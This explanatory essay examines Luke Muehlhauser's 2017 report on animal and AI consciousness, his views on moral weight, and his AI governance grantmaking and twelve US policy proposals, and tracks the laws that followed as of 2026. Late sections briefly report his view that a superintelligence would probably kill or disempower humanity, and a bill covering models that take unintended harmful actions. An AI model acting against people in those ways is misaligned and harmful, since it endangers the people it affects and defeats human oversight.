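If this is right, an animal can use its eyes skilfully without any visual experience, so skilful behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness than it looks. But Fletcher's case doesn't show that consciousness requires a cortex. The dorsal stream also runs through the cortex, so the case suggests only that having one isn't enough. Muehlhauser thought the argument would need similar findings for the other senses, emotion and memory, but he didn't check for them. He also worried about "hidden qualia", experiences in the brain that the person can't introspect or report. If they exist, the dorsal stream might be conscious after all.

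There is also evidence that consciousness doesn't require a cortex. Children with hydranencephaly are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres, yet some of them laugh, fuss and prefer particular toys or tunes. In a survey of 108 of their main caregivers, 94% thought the child could feel pain. This evidence isn't decisive, because the children can't describe their experiences, often have some cortex left, and may have brains that reorganised early. Even if humans do need a cortex to be conscious, fish might not, because functions that moved into the cortex as mammals evolved may still take place elsewhere in other animals.

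Muehlhauser judged the case that consciousness requires a cortex to be weak or at best equivocal. This changed his overall view more than any positive discovery did. He had hoped to find a line among animals below which consciousness became much less likely, but the only one he found was between animals with a nervous system and those without.

### The probabilities

Muehlhauser wrote down his gut feelings about which species are conscious, then identified four factors behind them: how recently a species shared an ancestor with humans, how similar its brain is to ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how many neurons it has. He didn't combine these factors with a formula. He found it hard to justify a probability of consciousness above 95% for any nonhuman species, or below 5% for any animal with at least a hundred or so times as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, which has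 302.

| Being | Neurons (rough) | Conscious, as defined by example | Conscious in a way he intuitively cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86 billion | >99% | >99% |
| Chimpanzees | 28 billion | 85% | 90% |
| Cows | 10 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Chickens | 221 million | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 12 million | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit flies | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crabs | 100,000 | 7% | 20% |
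| AlphaGo | n/a | <5% | <5% |

The third column gives the probability that a normally functioning adult of that species is conscious at all. The last column is higher because he suspects that, on reflection, he would care about a slightly wider range of mental processes than the definition covers. Neither column measures how conscious an animal is or how much its experiences matter.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the only software in the table. Muehlhauser could largely trace what it was doing and saw nothing that looked like consciousness. He didn't give it a lower probability because many scholars hold theories that seem to imply it was conscious.

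Muehlhauser calls the numbers "made-up" and says he doesn't argue for them in the report. He publishes them to give other people something definite to disagree with. He writes that he is "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on them. Six months later he described this way of writing in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), where he asks authors to open with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are and why. He uses the consciousness report as an example.

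Open Philanthropy acted on Muehlhauser's comparison of chickens and fish rather than on his exact figures. He could find no good reason to think chickens were much more likely to be conscious than fish, people kill far more fish, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap. By late June 2017, his colleague Lewis Bollard had recommended more than $1 million in grants for fish welfare. That decision relies only on the two probabilities being close, so it is better supported than either figure.

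### Objections and replies

Readers questioned him that month on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Hi, I’m Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness* (2017). One asked how there could be a 10% chance that fruit flies are conscious if consciousness has no objective boundary. On that view, whether a fly is conscious depends on what you mean by "conscious", just as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it depends on what you mean by "sound". Muehlhauser replied that he thinks this way about nearly everything, including mountains, but still talks about the likelihood that a city has a mountain in it because qualifying every sentence would be too cumbersome.

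The reader accepted this but thought it riskier for consciousness than for mountains, especially with small minds. That seems right. The 10% reflects both doubt about what happens inside a fly and doubt about what we should call conscious. Research on flies can reduce only the first kind of doubt.

Another reader asked why a funder should rely on one employee's moral preferences. Muehlhauser doesn't believe in objective moral facts, and thinks moral judgments are about what a person would value with more knowledge and more time to think. The reader called this a niche theory and suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff had picked it up from each other. Muehlhauser answered that nobody can settle moral philosophy before making grants, that the colleagues most involved in such questions gave this family of theories unusual weight, and that the people making the animal grants disagreed with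 many of his intuitions. He didn't show that the theory is right, but the objection mostly affects the last column of the table. Readers with other views can still use the evidence about brains and behaviour.

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about suffering in very simple systems, thought Muehlhauser counted too few things as possibly conscious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), the two agreed on physicalism, functionalism and the fuzzy boundaries of consciousness. Tomasik reasoned that if consciousness is a matter of how closely something fits a concept, everything fits at least slightly, even an electron. Muehlhauser called this view "pan-everythingism about everything" and objected that nobody treats other concepts this way. He argued that an electron isn't furniture to some tiny degree, and that someone who loves Ukrainian brutalist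 architecture has no reason to feel a little affection for sea slugs.

Tomasik answered that tiny amounts matter to anyone trying to maximise a total, since the universe contains roughly 10^80 electrons. Muehlhauser is more convincing about how concepts work, but he still needs a rule for where moral concern drops to zero, and his report doesn't give one. Tomasik himself didn't fully trust his conclusion, and gave some weight to other moral theories so that electrons wouldn't dominate everything.

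The philosopher Keith Frankish, a leading illusionist, doubted that the broad question was worth asking. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), he would ask what abilities and preferences fish have, and use the answer to decide how to treat them. He thought a being needs preferences about its own internal states to matter morally, which rules out a chess computer that only "wants" to win. Muehlhauser largely agreed about the concept of consciousness. He wrote in the report that he expected "consciousness" to break down into many separate capacities, and that he was reluctantly using the word until that happened.

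Muehlhauser had suggested writing simple programs to find out which features of a mind we care about, but Frankish expected the low-level details of the code to make little difference to anyone's moral intuitions. Muehlhauser tried it anyway with the programmer Buck Shlegeris, and reported the result in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (2017). Their program stores each colour it "sees" as a number from 0 to 255, but its reasoning system can access only the differences between colours. It can therefore infer that one colour is closer to a second than to a third, but not what any colour is in itself. It also concludes that another agent might see the whole spectrum reversed. People make similar judgments, and some philosophers take them as evidence that experience is more than information processing.

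Muehlhauser didn't think the program was close to being a moral patient. The work took more effort and taught him less than he had hoped, and he stopped.

### How much would each animal matter?

A conscious fish could matter far less morally than a human, or more. Muehlhauser considered such differences in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018), which he described as brainstorming. He asked how important ten seconds of a trout's experience of an injury would be compared with ten seconds of a human's experience of the same injury. The answer might depend on how intense and unified the experience is, and how fast the animal's mind runs. If a hummingbird has three times as many moments of experience per minute as a human, a minute of its pleasure might count three times as much.

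Muehlhauser gives ranges for moral weight that somebody with certain intuitions might be 80% confident in, with a human set at 1. The range is 0.00005 to 10 for chickens and 0.000001 to 20 for fruit flies. The low ends are explained by the possibility that animals with simpler brains might feel much less. Faster minds and possibly more intense experiences help explain the high ends.

He warns against multiplying these weights by the probabilities in the 2017 table because of the two-envelope problem. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to matter a tenth as much as a human or ten times as much. If we measure in human units, the chicken is worth (0.1 + 10)/2 = 5.05 humans on average. If we measure in chicken units, the human is worth 5.05 chickens on average. Which species comes out ahead therefore depends on the unit, even though the beliefs are the same.

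People still multiplied the probabilities of consciousness by the moral weights. One forum user spread the odds evenly across the logarithm of the chicken's range of weights, multiplied by the 80% probability in the 2017 table, and found that a chicken's expected weight was more than twice a human's. By our arithmetic, the median weight in that distribution is about 0.02 times a human's, and the average is much higher because of the small chance that chickens matter enormously.

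*Welfare and moral weights*, a later series on the forum, resolves the contradiction by using human welfare as the fixed unit, on the grounds that we directly value welfare as humans know it. This raises the priority of animals, but the answer still depends on the extreme values in a guessed range. The guesses are also disputed. *The Acuity Problem*, a forum post from August 2026, questions whether we can infer how intensely a being can feel from the number of levels of intensity it can experience.

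### Research since 2017

Many scientists are now more confident that animals are conscious than Muehlhauser was. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects and crabs. His figures for flies and crabs are consistent with this, but his 70% for chickens looks cautious by comparison. In 2017 he guessed that most specialists would find his numbers for vertebrates too low. He thought they trusted published studies more than he did, and that people who doubt animal consciousness rarely make a career of studying it.

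His low opinion of the theories has held up. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, an international group, published a large experiment in *Nature* that tested global workspace theory against a rival, integrated information theory. The results contradicted important predictions of both. Graziano has described six theories that would fit within illusionism. He argues that any workable theory will need some element of illusionism, because the brain's models of itself are never fully accurate.

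Researchers on AI consciousness have relied on theories of consciousness more than Muehlhauser did. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness from several leading theories and checked AI systems against them. Like Muehlhauser, they assumed functionalism. They found that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was.

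Some technology executives and philosophers now call the apparent consciousness of chatbots an illusion, meaning that chatbots only seem to be conscious. This is a different claim from Muehlhauser's illusionism about human experience. The low probability of consciousness he gave AlphaGo doesn't apply to chatbots, because he based it partly on being able to trace what the program did. He wrote in 2017 that he began to worry about a program's moral status when it became too complicated to follow, and nobody can fully follow a large language model. He also considered people's reports of their own experience the best evidence of consciousness. Chatbots' reports are much weaker evidence, because chatbots learned to talk about experience from human writing.

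## What does he think governments and funders should do about AI?

When Muehlhauser began directing Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, he had plenty of money to give but was sure about few policies. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) explains why. The grants aimed to improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A funder can only work towards that through intermediate goals, such as a particular law, and he found it hard to name many that would clearly help.

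Like any funder, Muehlhauser was unsure whether a campaign would succeed, but he was also unsure whether success would be good, which he calls "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by growing the economy, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

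That second doubt can make a grant much less cost-effective. In a footnote he considers a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing. On average it produces 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If 15 of those 40 percentage points are instead chances of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 25 − 15 = 10 units. Each unit then costs $100,000, four times as much, even though the grant is just as likely to have an effect.

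Muehlhauser mostly funded work that would be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. This included research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships and career advice for people entering the field, and training for officials. He also backed a few specific goals, such as better methods for checking that an advanced system will behave as intended. The biggest early grant was $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported in 2019 that Open Philanthropy had by then given just over $110 million to work on AI, so CSET accounted for about half.

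His model of success came from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, two foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who wrote a law that year to help the successor states secure and dismantle them. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser uses this only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and doesn't claim that AI poses similar risks. The example is also a lucky one, since almost everyone agreed that loose warheads were bad, while he had no goal for AI that was nearly as clear.

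### Why he told people to wait

Muehlhauser wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) for people who already shared his concern for the very long-term future. He said he had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, and that they agreed on very little. They didn't even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He suspected that there was less agreement than a few years earlier.

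He also had trouble finding people to fund. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world put the long-term future first, and few of them knew much about AI policy. Funding people outside that group would have been easier if he could have told them which goals to pursue. Even giving them research questions was hard, because how someone approaches a question depends on why they want the answer.

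He advised preparing for an "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions would be made. People could build skills and earn credibility over years of service in government or at a leading company, and then use them during that period. He guessed that the period, if it came before 2100, would probably start between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He expected the decisions to be made by security and technology officials in the US, China and a few other places, companies with huge computing resources, and perhaps a few chip firms.

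Much of that looks right in 2026, although he named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as example companies and left out OpenAI. His career advice depended more on timing. Someone who joined a government department in 2021 would have been well placed for a crunch in 2040. If the crunch has already begun, that person has had five years to become influential, which isn't long in a civil service.

### The twelve ideas

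By April 2023 Muehlhauser was confident enough to publish *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. In it he recalls his earlier doubts and writes that much has changed since then. He mentions recent advances in AI and the many people asking him for proposals, but he doesn't say which evidence showed whether any particular policy would do more good than harm. He thinks the US generally regulates too much, but he makes an exception for AI because, he says, half the experts see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He doesn't say how large a chance counts as reasonable.

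The post's caveats are almost as long as its ideas, and Muehlhauser wrote that it "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone". He said that he was giving his own opinions, though none of the ideas was originally his, and that nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail to put into practice. He also said that any of them might do more harm than good.

Several of the ideas, which depend on each other, come from compute governance, the use of control over advanced chips and large computing clusters to monitor or limit AI development. A government that wants to impose security rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has to know who is building them, so Muehlhauser proposes requiring a licence to build them. Developers could easily evade this by training models on computers the government doesn't know about, so he also proposes tracking the chips and licensing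 anyone who gathers large numbers of them. Security features built into the chips could then show whether owners were following the rules and shut the chips down remotely in an emergency.

None of this would work if AI research still needed only a few computers, as Muehlhauser had assumed in 2012.

| Idea | What it was meant to prevent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models, with some limits on access | Spread of the riskiest models | The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule in 2025 |
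| Security features on advanced chips | Smuggling and hidden training runs | Proposed in Congress for exported chips |
| Tracking chips and licensing big clusters | Secret concentrations of computing power | Export licences, but no licence for US clusters |
| Licence to develop frontier models | Dangerous projects the government can't see | No licence; New York registers large developers |
| Information security rules | Theft of dangerous models | Some states make developers publish their plans |
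| Safety tests and independent audits | Reliance on developers' own word | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Funding for safety research | Capabilities outrunning safety methods | A $20 million federal programme began in 2023 |
| Funding for defensive security research | Theft of dangerous models | A federal contest (2023–25) funded general cyber defence |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Rivals avoiding joint safety work for fear of prosecution | Still without a draft text in mid-2025 |
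| Incident reporting | Repeated accidents and unnoticed near misses | Law in California; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Clearer liability for developers | Too little spending on safety | Part of a draft federal bill |
| Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | A dangerous run that nobody can stop | California's governor vetoed a version in 2024 |

### What became law

The federal government came closest to following the list under President Biden. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including its security and test results, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report those too. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's administration had issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights (the trained numbers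 needed to run a copy) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

States have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

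These states have adopted some of the rules Muehlhauser proposed, but none of them licenses training or tracks chips, which he thought the other rules depended on. They can do without these measures because only a few companies build frontier models and everybody knows who they are. This suggests that he overstated how much the other rules need a licence. But a developer that wanted to hide would be as hard to find as he feared, and New York's register only covers developers that sign up.

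Chip controls have grown mainly to restrain China. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Congress has also considered the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report their location. Muehlhauser's proposal would also cover big clusters inside the US, where most of the leading companies train their models.

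*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would bring back some of the rest. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas Muehlhauser wanted companies to need a licence before developing one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Muehlhauser had asked for liability rules that dealt with models carrying out actions, at a time when few models could.

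Since he took all twelve ideas from other people, a law that resembles one of them is no evidence that he influenced it.

### Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted and criticised the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He could accept some of the rules if regulators applied them liberally. He noted that new iPhones need regulatory approval and that phones have kept improving. He asked how strict the standard for licensing, security and testing would be, and who would decide.

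He was much more hostile to security features on chips, which he called "a proposal for a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. He expected them to drive activity underground, and asked whether he could still bring a computer home from Mexico. He also questioned whether limits on access to models amounted to a ban on open source. He opposed making suppliers of a general-purpose technology liable for what people do with it, and complained that the fears behind these proposals had "never even been modeled".

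Muehlhauser's list partly addresses this concern, because his rules apply to cutting-edge chips and to models above a high threshold of computing power, such as the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023. A laptop from Mexico would fall far below that threshold. He also wanted regulators to be able to get the information they need from chips without exposing trade secrets.

But thresholds are a weak defence in the long run, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, one of the studies Muehlhauser found most informative in 2021, estimated that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every sixteen months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes $1 billion of computing to train would take about $5.5 million of computing ten years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A government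 would then have to let such models through or monitor far more people, which is the outcome Cowen feared. Controls like these are better at delaying access to a capability than at preventing it permanently. The problem arises sooner with open-source models, since nobody can control the export of a model that anyone can download.

Cowen is partly right about modelling. Open Philanthropy had published quantitative work on when transformative AI might arrive and how it might affect economic growth. Muehlhauser's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had also estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070, in 2021, by multiplying his probabilities for six premises. He got about 5% and later raised the figure to more than 10%. His calculation makes the argument explicit, but the inputs are one person's judgments, and an economist would want more from a model.

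Cowen also asked, teasingly, whether Muehlhauser was a "closet accelerationist". The government subsidises AI through military research and public universities, and Muehlhauser's list doesn't propose cutting those subsidies. If AI is that dangerous, ending a subsidy seems like a smaller imposition than monitoring chips. One possible reason for the omission, suggested by his earlier posts, is that he didn't know whether slower progress would help. Most of the twelve ideas would give governments more knowledge and control without committing them to a slowdown.

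### Research or advocacy?

Muehlhauser's grants kept favouring research and training after he published the list, and some people in the field thought this was a mistake. In a series of forum posts in 2025, an advocate who had helped draft model AI legislation counted at least three researchers for every advocate in AI governance. He argued that this had left many policies "orphaned", because nobody had turned them into a bill or taken them to a politician. His examples included stricter liability, monitoring of computing power, public money for safety research and an antitrust waiver, all close to items on Muehlhauser's list two years before. He wrote that nobody had drafted even a sample letter for the waiver.

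Muehlhauser had already given his reasons in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a reply to what he saw as misconceptions about his employer. Its AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies themselves, but they funded many groups that developed and promoted ideas, often conflicting ones. Most of the money went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge because the teams were still very unsure how large the risks were, which ones mattered most and what would reduce them.

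That was a strong reason in 2020, but it became weaker once he had twelve policies that he tentatively expected to reduce the risk. His own diagnosis also supports the critics' case. In a comment written before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI in mid-2025, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risk.

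The same comment is his plainest public statement of how dangerous he thinks AI is. Since 2010 he has thought, judging by the arguments alone, that a superintelligence built in a world much like today's would probably kill everyone or leave them "severely disempowered". He is more agnostic once he gives weight to other people's opinions and to historical comparisons. He wants people who are surer than he is to make their case loudly, but he thinks public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. He credits dozens of people working quietly for years with most concrete progress, including government AI safety institutes, companies' safety policies and the chip export controls.

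One commenter tentatively guessed that this quiet work had done more harm than good. He thought the export controls were feeding an arms race with China, and that Biden's executive order had made AI risk a partisan issue by combining extinction risk with more familiar political disputes. If he is right about the order, it is an example of sign uncertainty in a policy that had looked like a success, and a reason not to rush to advocate whatever policies are ready.

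Critics also said that conservative groups had trouble getting money. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of his employer's funds, didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said his team recommended such work to other donors, with millions of dollars available, and had found only a few good opportunities in years of looking. The commenter thought the team wasn't meeting the right people and that founders had learned not to try.

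### Too much money, too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, used to struggle to find uses for its AI money but now lacks enough staff to give it away. A spring 2026 recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that its AI teams expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures that year, and that a new grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in the first twelve months. Because the teams expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, they now spend more time identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders for them, and they closed a call for proposals to make time for this.

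The projects they wanted included technology for verifying agreements, specialised outside auditors and a credible scorecard of AI companies. The first two would provide things that the 2023 list required but that did not yet exist. This approach to funding is more directive than the one Muehlhauser described in 2020, because someone has to decide what is missing.

A reader who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund found the shortage hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why nobody had sent it. Muehlhauser answered that some groups wanted a wider mix of donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet the bar, and others were waiting for a staff member to look at them. He added that founding new organisations takes far more time than answering applications. The last two reasons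 support hiring, but they also mean that good groups are left short of money while a small team looks for better ones.

Caleb Watney, who took over most of the US policy grants in July 2026, starts from a similar uncertainty. He argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that many disputes about AI policy are really disputes about which future is coming. He wants to build institutions that can adapt as they learn and keep mistakes fixable.

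### Is the funder too close to the companies?

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with evidence and reason, is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He is writing about the movement as a whole, in which Coefficient Giving has its roots. But the criticism also applies to Muehlhauser's grantmaking, because he was on Anthropic's board until 2024 while directing grants meant to shape how governments treat AI companies.

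His fullest answer is in a 2024 post, where he wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers. His team supported groups that regularly backed policies almost all of these companies opposed. When readers doubted this, he posted a list of examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. He later corrected the list because two of the people on it worked for a publication that his employer had never funded.

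The financial link is harder to deal with. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Ben Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said that Coefficient Giving didn't have the personal stakes that the people running the rival companies have. He also argued that philanthropy should pay for guardrails because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

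Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the fortunes made when Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. He cites an estimate that the two listings could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion across all causes, while Coefficient Giving was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depends on the listings. Anthropic went public on 19 November, the day Williams's article appeared.

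Berger's answer covers loyalty to one company over another, but not the incentive that comes from donors whose wealth rises and falls with the value of AI companies. A strict licensing law could lower that value, leaving those donors with less money to fund the case for licensing. There is no evidence that this has changed any of Muehlhauser's grants, and his list includes rules that would cost Anthropic money. Donors with no stake in the industry would still make the grants easier to trust, and in 2024 Muehlhauser said he hoped for several more funders as large as Good Ventures.
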